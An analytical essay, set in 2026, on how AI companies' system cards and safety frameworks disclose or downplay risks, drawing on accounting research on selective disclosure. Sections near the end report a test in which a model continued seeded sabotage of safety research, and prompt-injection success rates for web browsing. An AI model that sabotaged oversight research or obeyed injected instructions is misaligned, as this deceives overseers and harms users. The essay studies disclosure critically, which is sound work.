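| Manipulation and persuasion | Influence campaigns tested in the system card | Removed in 2025 | Added in 2025 |

OpenAI and Google made opposite decisions about persuasion within six months. OpenAI's December 2023 framework tracked persuasion, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a borderline "medium" risk in that category. OpenAI removed the category in its 2025 revision and said it would rely on its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), so a result like GPT-4o's would no longer get its own rating.

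That September, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its safety framework, meaning the misuse of a model to substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the company had developed new tests for it. Both companies could read the same research on persuasion, so they probably differed mainly over what belongs in a safety framework. A reporter working from OpenAI's list will ask whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but may never ask how well it can change voters' minds.

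The wording of a threshold matters too. Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On November 9, 2026, the company wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met this threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors in a securities filing that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. But anyone who read only the system card would have seen only the less alarming statement.

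### When a company rewrites its own rules

Companies revise these frameworks often. Anthropic (2026) lists five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, most with a "redline", a copy that marks every change. Outsiders don't always get this much help. Mowshowitz warned readers in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* not to rely on OpenAI's own list of changes because it was incomplete. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version was the first that Google DeepMind published without a press release.

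The most controversial changes are to companies' promises to pause development. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve companies' policies. But the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

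For the index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3. Reviewers called the weaker pledges a "moving goalpost", and one blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". Anthropic still came first overall with a C+, and its framework got the highest grade, a B-. The reviewers thought the framework was the most detailed, with clear definitions and outside review of its Risk Reports.

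The new policy also changed what critics could accuse Anthropic of. Under the old policy, the company would have broken its own rules if a model had become too capable for its safeguards, so a critic could ask whether that had happened and, if so, why the company was still training. Now the critic has to argue that the new promise is worse than the old one. That complaint is weaker, and it will probably fade as people forget the earlier version. The public also learns little from it about what the model can do, because it concerns the company's promises.

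The change at least made news, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* led with it. Reporters could hardly have covered the retreat if no company had written the promise down. Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panelists share its concerns.

A more basic problem is that the institute depends on the companies for most of its evidence. It uses their system cards, policies and survey answers, and four of the nine companies didn't answer the survey. It acknowledges that it can't verify their claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. But it can choose its own questions, and in 2026 it added one indicator on serious incidents and another on military use.

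Anthropic (2026) said the February rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, defended the change with reservations. GovAI valued the new Risk Reports, although they still rely largely on self-reporting, and thought it better for a company to admit its constraints than to retain promises it wouldn't keep. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That seems like an accurate description of the trade-off to me, but a weak promise still gives outsiders less to enforce, even if it is honest.

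### What companies report and what they leave out

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is broader than the safety frameworks. Since 2023 its researchers have scored AI companies on 100 indicators, which cover how a company builds a model, what the model can do and what happens after release. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in the December 2025 edition, the latest on the project's website.

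The fall is hard to interpret because the indicators changed in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several others stricter. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Much of the rise in 2024 also came from a change of method. That year, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

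Some of the decline was real, however. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, compared with 5 for Anthropic and 2 for Amazon. IBM scored 95 on the same indicators, so a company that wanted to meet the new standard could.

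Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, how people use their models and how the models affect the economy. They usually reported tests of abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model trained on the test questions may score well by reproducing memorized answers, so readers can't tell from the score how it would do on new questions.

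Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, the risk of embarrassment can lead a company to disclose about as much as its rivals, but no more.

The cards also give some dangers far more space than others. The Future of Life Institute counted the pages in several companies' 2025 cards:

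| Models | Length of card | Pages on severe risks | Pages on ordinary safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 122 | 36 | 10.5 |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (a later, longer version) | 17 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 1 | 2 |

Three of the four companies gave at least twice as many pages to the severe risks their frameworks cover, such as weapons and cyberattacks, as to ordinary safety tests. Page counts are a crude measure, though, because a short section can be more informative than a long one.

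Smaller developers often write little about safety of any kind. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than 90% described the model's architecture, its computing requirements and how the developer had measured its performance. About 65% mentioned safety tests and about 60% mentioned bias, often superficially. Only about 20% discussed how to interpret the model's inner workings.

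Popular models don't have more thorough cards either. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most-downloaded models on the same site. Almost all had a card, and 75.2% of the models had some safety-specific content. They counted safety-related keywords and found that the number depended on who made the model and had almost no relation to how often people downloaded it. This method can overstate how informative a card is, because a keyword can appear in a bare warning that a model "may generate harmful content", which gives no information about when the model fails.

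### What polluters choose to disclose

*Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou, 2016) measures whether companies report their minor environmental problems and leave out their major ones. It covers 4,750 public companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. For each company, it compares the share of environmental impacts the company disclosed with the share of its total environmental damage those impacts caused.

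Suppose a company has ten kinds of impact and reports eight of them, but the other two cause 70% of the damage. It has disclosed 80% of its impacts but only 30% of its damage. Someone who only counted the items in its report would think the company was very open. The 50-percentage-point gap is a measure of selective disclosure.

Companies that did more damage were less selective in what they disclosed, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny and pressure from global norms. The researchers looked at conditions that make it easier for outsiders to investigate a company and complain about it, such as the presence of environmental groups and the protection of civil liberties. These are correlations, and countries with active environmental groups differ from others in many ways. A company can also have a small gap while disclosing little. One that reports nothing has disclosed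 0% of its impacts and 0% of its damage, so it has no gap.

Nobody can yet do the same calculation for AI. Researchers can estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, but they have no agreed estimate of the damage from a model that gives users flattering answers or dangerous information about viruses. The Stanford index avoids the problem by counting indicators. Mamirov and colleagues use weights, giving 25% of the total score to safety evaluation and 5% to hardware, software and energy use, but the weights are their own judgment. A company that disagrees with the weights can say it has reported what matters most, and outsiders have no accepted measure to prove it wrong.

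The environmental study suggests looking for pressure from outsiders who investigate companies, as environmental groups investigate polluters. Chae and colleagues found that having many users doesn't lead to better safety information, perhaps because people who download a free model rarely investigate its developer. Some of the most effective investigators of AI companies have been people suing them.

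### Two subjects that came from outside

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described the model's training data in general terms: public information from the internet, private data from third parties, material from paid contractors, data from users who had agreed to share it, and synthetic data. Readers couldn't tell from this list which books the company had used or how it had obtained them.

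A group of authors had already sued Anthropic in 2024, and a court can require a company to hand over evidence. Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling described how Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and had also bought printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. He ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, a sum that Wan and colleagues also mention.

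The lawsuit revealed facts that no system card had contained, but it didn't make companies much more open about their data. Several months later, Wan and colleagues still found training data to be one of the most opaque subjects. The AI Accountability Lab found that, in August 2026, none of the summaries required by European law mentioned the disputed data sources. Companies have a reason to omit these sources, since a list of the books they used could help other authors sue.

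Harm to distressed users became a public issue in a similar way, but in this case OpenAI changed what it published. In 2025, newspapers reported on people whose delusions seemed to have grown during long conversations with ChatGPT. In August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had weakened its safeguards over time.

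That October, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages amount to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI also reported that an updated version of GPT-5 responded as the company wanted in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version.

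OpenAI was already testing how its models responded to users who talked about suicide or self-harm. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance on the chatbot and other mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models. Outsiders can't check its weekly estimates of how many users show signs of distress, because only OpenAI has the conversations and it decides what counts as a sign. But outsiders previously had no estimate of the scale, and they can now ask whether the figures are improving. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists another community safety report from a year later, with new protections for teenagers.

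Both subjects reached the public through lawsuits, but only one led to new tests and figures. Two differences may explain why. OpenAI could publish the number of distressed users together with evidence that its new model treated them better, whereas Anthropic couldn't improve its record of past downloads by retraining a model. The public also wanted OpenAI to fix a problem, while the authors wanted payment, which a company can provide without publishing anything about its next model. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that outside pressure changes a card more easily when the company has progress to report.

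The new tests did not lead OpenAI to add distress to the dangers its framework tracks. One reviewer for the AI Safety Index criticized the industry's focus as "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)".

### The case for a fixed list

A company that chose new tests for every model could report only the ones the model passed. A list of tests written in advance makes this harder, and lets readers compare a model with its predecessor and notice when a result disappears. A watchdog could easily enforce xAI's limit on dishonesty because the company had named a test and a number before it released the model.

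A short list also concentrates effort on the worst outcomes. If a model adds a one in 10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 50 million people, it causes an average of 5,000 deaths a year, even though in almost every year nobody dies. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real probability. When a harm has already happened, reporters can interview the victims' families and the families can sue, which puts pressure on companies. A pandemic that hasn't happened has no victims, so if companies don't test for it, outsiders are unlikely to force them to.

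*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people who developed the idea of these policies with METR in 2023, says they are also meant to get companies to build protections sooner. If a company has declared that a model with some ability is unsafe without certain protections, it has a reason to build them quickly.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required its strictest security for work with Astra and monitored the model whenever it used tools. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold.

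OpenAI said it was slowing down because of both the threshold and a recent security incident involving Hugging Face. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a close reading of the 2025 framework, had noted that the company hadn't yet specified how it would respond to a critical threshold. Outsiders learned about the danger because of the list, but they had no earlier promise against which to judge OpenAI's response.

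The argument from comparability is weaker between companies. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reported tests of hacking ability, but each used a different set of exercises, so readers couldn't rank their models by score. The 2026 index found that companies rarely give their thresholds as numbers. Companies can also rewrite their lists of risks several times a year, so the lists aren't very fixed.

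Governments, rather than companies, can set part of the list of risks to assess. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the Code, so it must give European officials an assessment of manipulation even though it removed persuasion from its own framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit the European and Californian rules (OpenAI, 2026).

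A legal list of risks can leave out the same harms as a company's list. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to a hundred separate suicides, they would fall outside this definition because they would not be a single incident.

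## Wording, order and length

A company can describe its test results in sentences that are all true and still leave readers with a better opinion of the model than the results support. It decides what goes into the summary, which older model to compare against, how favorably to describe each result and how much other text surrounds it. Accounting researchers have studied these choices in annual reports and earnings announcements, where they can compare a company's wording with its later performance.

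### Summaries and comparisons

Many readers get no further than the top of a document. In *Emphasis on Pro Forma versus GAAP Earnings in Quarterly Press Releases* (2005), Robert Bowen, Angela Davis and Dawn Matsumoto studied companies that reported two measures of profit, one that followed official accounting rules and one they defined themselves. The companies tended to emphasize whichever made them look better. Both numbers were in the press release, but a reader in a hurry was less likely to see the less flattering one.

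AI companies face the same choice when they reduce dozens of tests to a few labels. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The scorecard in OpenAI's card for GPT-4o rated the model's overall risk "medium" because persuasion was medium and the other categories were lower. Samadi thinks such scorecards are useful but warns that readers may remember the label and forget the threshold and test behind it.

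How good a result looks also depends on what readers compare it with. Suppose a company made $13 million last year, including a one-off gain of $3 million from selling a building, and makes $11 million this year. That is a fall from $13 million, but if the company points out the one-off gain, readers will compare this year with $10 million and see a rise. Catherine Schrand and Beverly Walther found in *Strategic Benchmarks in Earnings Announcements* (2000) that managers were more likely to mention last year's one-off gains than last year's one-off losses. Mentioning a loss would have raised the figure that this year's result had to beat.

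In its June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic wrote that misaligned behavior was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". In the system card's summary, Anthropic added that the model was slightly behind Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 was a sensible baseline for most customers because they couldn't use Mythos Preview. But someone who read only that sentence of the announcement wouldn't learn that Anthropic had already built a model that behaved a little better.

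### Tone and hedging

For *Tone Management* (2014), Xuan Huang, Siew Hong Teoh and Yinglei Zhang looked for unjustified cheerfulness in about 14,500 annual earnings press releases from 1997 to 2007. They subtracted the number of negative words in each release from the number of positive ones and divided by the total word count, so a 1,000-word release with 30 positive and 10 negative words would score 0.02. A company with good results has reason to sound cheerful, so the researchers also estimated what each release should have scored, given the company's performance, risk and complexity. They called the difference between the actual and expected scores abnormal tone. If the expected score for the example release were 0.012, its abnormal tone would be 0.008, or eight extra positive words per thousand.

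Companies whose releases had an abnormally positive tone went on to have lower earnings and cash flows. Their share prices rose when the release came out, then tended to fall over the next two quarters. The tone was also more positive when a company had only just met an earnings target, or was about to issue shares or buy another company. It became less positive before managers received stock options, which are worth more to them if the share price is low on the day of the grant. It's hard to see why honest managers would become gloomier just when a low share price suited them, though honest optimism could explain some of the other results. These are averages over thousands of releases, so the tone of a single release proves very little.

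System cards have no equivalent of next year's earnings, so researchers can't easily estimate how positive a card should be. As an unusual check on the June card, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a draft of the alignment section and access to many internal company discussions, then asked whether the draft was a fair summary. The model answered favorably, and Anthropic published the answer with the comment that its tone was perhaps slightly warmer than the accompanying list of concerns merited. Claude also wrote that staff had expected some of the regressions as side effects of other improvements, and that the card didn't explain those decisions.

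Counting positive words can miss reassurance. In the card's summary, Anthropic says that problems in conversations about suicide and self-harm "were largely dealt with by updates to the claude.ai system prompt". A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, and this one applies only to Anthropic's own app. Companies that build other products on the model have to write their own. The quoted sentence contains no especially positive words, but its passive construction makes the problems sound more fully solved than they were. Later in the card, though, Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable protections.

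Hedging can also make a finding seem smaller. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) inserted the start of an attempt to sabotage safety research into Mythos 5's record of its own actions, then tested whether the model would continue the sabotage. It did so significantly more often than earlier models. The institute called the increase "noteworthy", but was unsure what it meant for real use. In its list of key findings, Anthropic said that the model continued such behavior more readily, but that the company did not find this "fully novel or actively dangerous". Both descriptions are defensible, but Anthropic's would probably make a reader less inclined to look up the numbers.

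### Long and difficult documents

Feng Li's *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence* (2008) covers more than 50,000 annual reports filed between 1994 and 2004. Li counted the words in each and calculated its Fog index, a standard measure of difficulty:

0.4 × (average number of words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

A report with an average of 25 words per sentence and 20% long words scores 18 on the Fog index, which users of the index usually consider unreadable. The average annual report scored above 19. Companies with lower earnings wrote longer and more difficult reports, and among profitable companies, those with more readable reports had longer-lasting profits. The relationship was modest, so readers could not reliably identify a failing company by how difficult its report was to read.

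The index is also crude. *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (Loughran and McDonald, 2014) points out that it counts words such as "company" and "management" as difficult, although investors know them. It would overstate the difficulty of a system card even more, since a card can hardly avoid "evaluation", "capability" and "biological".

A more basic objection is that complicated businesses need complicated reports. In a published discussion of Li's paper, Robert Bloomfield argued that bad news may simply take more explaining. A company with steady profits can report them in a sentence, while one with losses may have to describe a factory closure, a lawsuit and a change of strategy.

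Researchers have tried several ways to separate necessary complexity from deliberate complexity. Li used statistical controls for factors such as a company's size, its age and the number of businesses it runs, but controls work only for differences that a researcher can measure. In *Firm Performance, Reporting Goals, and Language Choices in Narrative Disclosures* (2018), Scott Asay, Robert Libby and Kristina Rennekamp instead ran an experiment in which experienced managers wrote about a company's results. Reports of poor performance were less readable, mainly when the managers had a stronger motive to make themselves look good, and the complexity of the business can't explain that difference.

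In *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures* (2018), Brian Bushee, Ian Gow and Daniel Taylor studied the conference calls in which managers discuss quarterly earnings with financial analysts. Analysts have little reason to make things harder to understand, so if they also use complex language, the subject probably requires it. The researchers used the analysts' language to estimate how much of the managers' complexity was necessary, and treated the rest as possible obfuscation. Necessary complexity was associated with smaller differences in what investors knew, and possible obfuscation with larger ones. Readers can make a similar comparison in a system card when an outside tester's own words appear beside the company's, as UK AISI's do.

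Christopher Aghamolla and Kevin Smith's *Strategic Complexity in Disclosure* (2023) is a theoretical paper, so it has no sample or measured effect. It models how managers choose the complexity of a report when some investors can process it better than others. A simplified example shows why a manager might choose a complex report. Suppose 100 companies publish reports that only experts can follow. Sixty have complicated businesses and an average quality of 5 out of 10. The other 40 have an average quality of 2 and made their reports difficult on purpose. Experts rate each company correctly. Other readers can't tell the companies apart, so they give each one the overall average of 3.8. They overrate the 40 companies by an average of 1.8 points and underrate the other 60 by an average of 1.2.

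This resembles Dye's explanation of silence, in which companies with bad results hide among companies that have no results. If every difficult report came from a company with something to hide, readers would soon treat difficulty as bad news. But honest companies with complicated businesses also write difficult reports, so readers can't tell from the difficulty alone which companies are hiding something.

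AI companies have a good argument for long cards. A model that browses the web, writes software and advises biologists needs more tests than a chatbot did in 2022, and critics complained when cards were short. But reading the 319-page card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 takes more than ten hours at two minutes a page. Samadi says length can itself make a card opaque, and judges a card by whether a reader can follow the reasoning from a test to a threshold, then to the safeguards and the decision to release. A long card can still meet this standard. Samadi praises Meta's report on its Muse Spark model for describing the risk before safeguards were applied, the safeguards, and the risk that remained, although he warns that its thoroughness may make readers confident too soon.

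### Changes since the last edition

Companies reuse most of their annual report from one year to the next, so the changes can be more informative than the rest of the text. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen used software to compare US public companies' regular filings from 1995 to 2014 with those the same companies made a year earlier. They then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying shares in the companies that changed their text least and betting against those that changed it most.

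The largest return came from changes to the risk factor section, as much as 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year, after adjusting for standard measures of investment risk. Companies that changed their text more also had worse profits later and were more likely to go bankrupt. Yet share prices barely reacted when the filings appeared, which suggests that investors hadn't compared them with the old ones, even though both versions were public.

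System cards are harder to compare, because each describes a new model and some of the tests are new too. Anthropic often explains a change, but not always where a reader would look. In a footnote to the June card, it says that it has stopped reporting the half of an outside security benchmark in which the user is the attacker. Under many tables, it warns that the scores for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it has updated the tests. For an explanation of how it checked one group of coding tests for memorized answers, it refers readers to the Mythos Preview card, published two months earlier.

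A card can also change after release. On June 25, sixteen days after publication, Anthropic corrected the card's summary, which had called the risk from misaligned behavior "low" where the body said "very low". The error had made the model sound more dangerous than Anthropic thought it was, so mistakes in a summary don't always favor the company. A changelog at the front of the card let readers see the correction.

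### Simula's review

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarizes a review by the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. Michael Riegler and his colleagues compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to see how open the cards were and how much of them an outsider could verify. They did not test the models.

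They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal software or its own evaluation methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Outsiders could not have repeated any of the tests at the time, because Anthropic had shut both models down worldwide in response to a US export-control order.

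The card supports this criticism. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, so most researchers could not check its scores. One of the mathematics results comes from a private set of 25 problems. Even when others can repeat a test, they may get a different score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, the benchmark's maintainer got 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Anthropic got 83% with the same configuration. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and its lead over GPT-5.5's best score of 83.4% is smaller than the difference between those two GPT-5.5 runs.

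Simula also concluded that Anthropic had reported several safety regressions quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. It said Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than earlier models to compromise safety research, less able to resist hidden malicious instructions, and worse at handling conversations about self-harm. The reviewers considered this reporting the clearest sign that the card made the model look better than the evidence showed.

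The reviewers did not regard Anthropic as unusually bad. They found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and similar limits on transparency in the cards from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic gave more information than either company about how its models compared with competitors' models and about contamination (when a model has seen test questions during training). But the reviewers also said that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination. They may have been thinking partly of the reference back to the Mythos Preview card.

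Simula's summary of the safety research result leaves out a condition, which makes the result sound worse than it was. UK AISI tested whether models would continue to compromise safety research after the researchers had made it look as though the model had already begun the sabotage. Mythos 5 did so 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview (hence "seven times") and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When the researchers gave it research tasks without that start, Mythos 5 never compromised them. It was also less likely than the earlier models to partly refuse to help with safety research. Simula is right about the placement, though, since the result doesn't appear in the card's executive summary.

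The self-harm claim is accurate, but it is a weaker example of quiet reporting. Anthropic tested whether the models responded appropriately throughout long simulated conversations:

| Model | Without Anthropic's app instructions | In Anthropic's app |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 58% | 96% |
| Mythos 5 | 54% | Not available |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% | 85% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | Not available |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% |

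Without the app's instructions, the new model had the lowest scores in the table, although the margins of error are wide (14 percentage points either way for Mythos 5). In the app, it had the highest. Anthropic mentioned "some regressions" on this subject in the executive summary, not only on page 79. However, readers of the summary couldn't tell that the results depended so much on where people used the model.

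Simula's remaining complaint was about a safeguard that made Fable 5 worse at some advanced tasks without telling the user. The safeguard was meant to stop people from using the model to build competing ones. Anthropic disclosed it in the first edition of the card, saying it would "not be visible to the user". Two days later Anthropic replaced it with a version in which the app passes such requests to an older model and notifies the user. The complaint therefore applies to the June 9 card but not the June 11 one.

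### One risk in the summary and the body

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file to make an AI model follow them instead of its user. In the June card's executive summary, Anthropic says Mythos 5 is "broadly comparable" to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview at resisting such attacks. It gives two examples, coding and operating a computer, in which the new model scored between the other two. It then singles out the best result so far on a benchmark run by Gray Swan, an outside security company.

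The detailed results support all of this. In coding tests without extra safeguards, 0.45% of attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded, compared with none on Mythos Preview and 7.03% on Opus 4.8. The models ranked in the same order in the computer-use tests. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers who had 100 attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 in 4.8% of cases, compared with 6.1% for Mythos Preview and 9.6% for Opus 4.8.

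In the card's summary, Anthropic highlights a result from the Gray Swan benchmark, a kind of test it trusts less than those in which attackers adapt to the model. It says in the body of the card that its models have done about as well as possible on this benchmark for several releases. It also warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", and says it runs adaptive tests for this reason.

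The summary doesn't mention web browsing, which Anthropic tested with adaptive attacks in 129 simulated settings. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the models used extended reasoning:

| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards in use at release | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |

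The first column alone supports the summary, because Mythos 5 is again between the other two. With the safeguards Anthropic was using at the time, shown in the second column, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 13 times as often as attacks on Opus 4.8. At least one attack worked in 25 of the 129 settings for Mythos 5, compared with 5 for Opus 4.8. The third column is the most reassuring, but it covers safeguards that Anthropic was still planning to introduce.

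The omission matters most to people choosing a model to browse the web for them. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic calls Fable 5 its "most robust generally-available model" against prompt injection. But Opus 4.8 was also generally available, and it was safer for browsing with the safeguards then in use. Anthropic could have made this clear by adding one sentence to the summary, giving the 6.5% and 0.5% figures and saying when it expected to introduce the new safeguards.

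## Legal liability and outside checks

The summary of Anthropic's June card left out the web-browsing results, but readers could find them because the company had printed them further down. Often outsiders have only the company's word. They can still learn something from it, but how much depends on how much the company wants to mislead them and what it stands to lose if it does. US law gives investors unusually strong protection against misleading statements, and Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus lets outsiders compare what the company tells investors with what it tells everyone else.

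### When readers have only the company's word

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a reader can believe a writer whose interests differ from the reader's. Suppose a model's safety is a number from 0 to 1, and every number is equally likely. The company knows the number, and readers try to guess it as accurately as they can. The company would like them to guess 0.1 too high, but not much more than that, because customers who trust a model too much will use it for work it can't do and then blame the company. The company can write whatever it likes without penalty, and nobody can check it.

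The company can't simply publish the number. If readers believed it, a company whose model was at 0.5 would publish 0.6. Readers would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the company would publish 0.7, and the published numbers would soon be meaningless.

A vaguer statement works better. Suppose companies write only "safe" or "unsafe", depending on whether the model is above or below some line t. Readers who see "unsafe" guess the middle of the lower range, t/2. Readers who see "safe" guess the middle of the upper range, (1 + t)/2. A company exactly on the line wants a guess of t + 0.1, and it must be equally happy with either word, so t + 0.1 has to be halfway between the two guesses:

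t + 0.1 = (t/2 + (1 + t)/2) / 2

The solution is t = 0.3. Readers guess 0.15 when they see "unsafe" and 0.65 when they see "safe". A company at 0.2 would like them to guess 0.3, and 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65, so it admits its model is unsafe. No company has a reason to use the wrong word. But "safe" covers everything from 0.3 to 1, so a reader can't tell a mediocre model from an excellent one.

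A third word wouldn't help. Companies always lean toward the more flattering word, so each range has to be 0.4 wider than the one below it to offset this. Even if the lowest range had no width, three ranges would need a total of 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and the scale is only 1 long.

The number of believable words depends on how much the company wants to exaggerate:

| How much safer the company wants to seem | Believable words | What each word covers |
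|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 |

In the last row, every company writes "safe", so readers learn nothing. The rows show the best cases. Readers may instead ignore whatever companies write. Companies then have no reason to choose their words carefully, so readers are right to ignore them.

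The ratings in Anthropic's Risk Reports are a little like these words. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company raised its rating for misalignment to "low" in August. Outsiders couldn't measure the risk themselves, but they could learn something from the change, because a company that only wanted to sound as safe as possible would have kept the old rating. They couldn't learn from it how much risk "low" allows.

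### What penalties and audits change

Suppose a regulator fines any company that publishes a false number. In Crawford and Sobel's standard example, a company's loss is the square of the distance between the guess it wants readers to make and the guess they make. If readers believe exact numbers, an honest company gets a guess 0.1 lower than it wants and loses 0.01. Without the fine, it could avoid this loss by exaggerating by 0.1. An expected fine above 0.01 therefore makes honesty the better choice, and readers can believe exact numbers again.

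The expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. In this example it has to exceed 0.01 to deter a lie, so the fine itself has to exceed 0.1 if the regulator catches one lie in ten, and 1 if it catches one in a hundred. Deterring a company that wants to exaggerate twice as much takes an expected fine four times as large, because the loss grows with the square of that amount. Audits raise the chance of detection, so a small fine with frequent audits can deter lying as well as a huge fine that a regulator almost never imposes.

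All this assumes that someone can prove the statement false. If a company publishes a 6.5% success rate for attacks on its model and the figure is wrong, a rival or an auditor may be able to show it by rerunning the test. It is much harder to disprove a claim that the safeguards are "robust". If a fine applies only to false statements, a cautious lawyer will prefer the vague claim or no claim at all, and readers will again have to interpret the company's silence.

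Penalties for leaving things out cause a different problem. A company might face 100 possible dangers, of which five are serious. It could be sued for omitting one, and adding a warning takes only a paragraph, so it will list all 100. Even if every warning is true, readers won't know which five to worry about.

US securities law creates both pressures. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of newly issued shares can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the company's registration statement, or over a material omission. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks selling the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly, which gives them a reason to question what the company has written. In 1995 Congress gave some protection to forecasts that carry meaningful warnings, but that protection doesn't cover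 a company's first public sale of shares.

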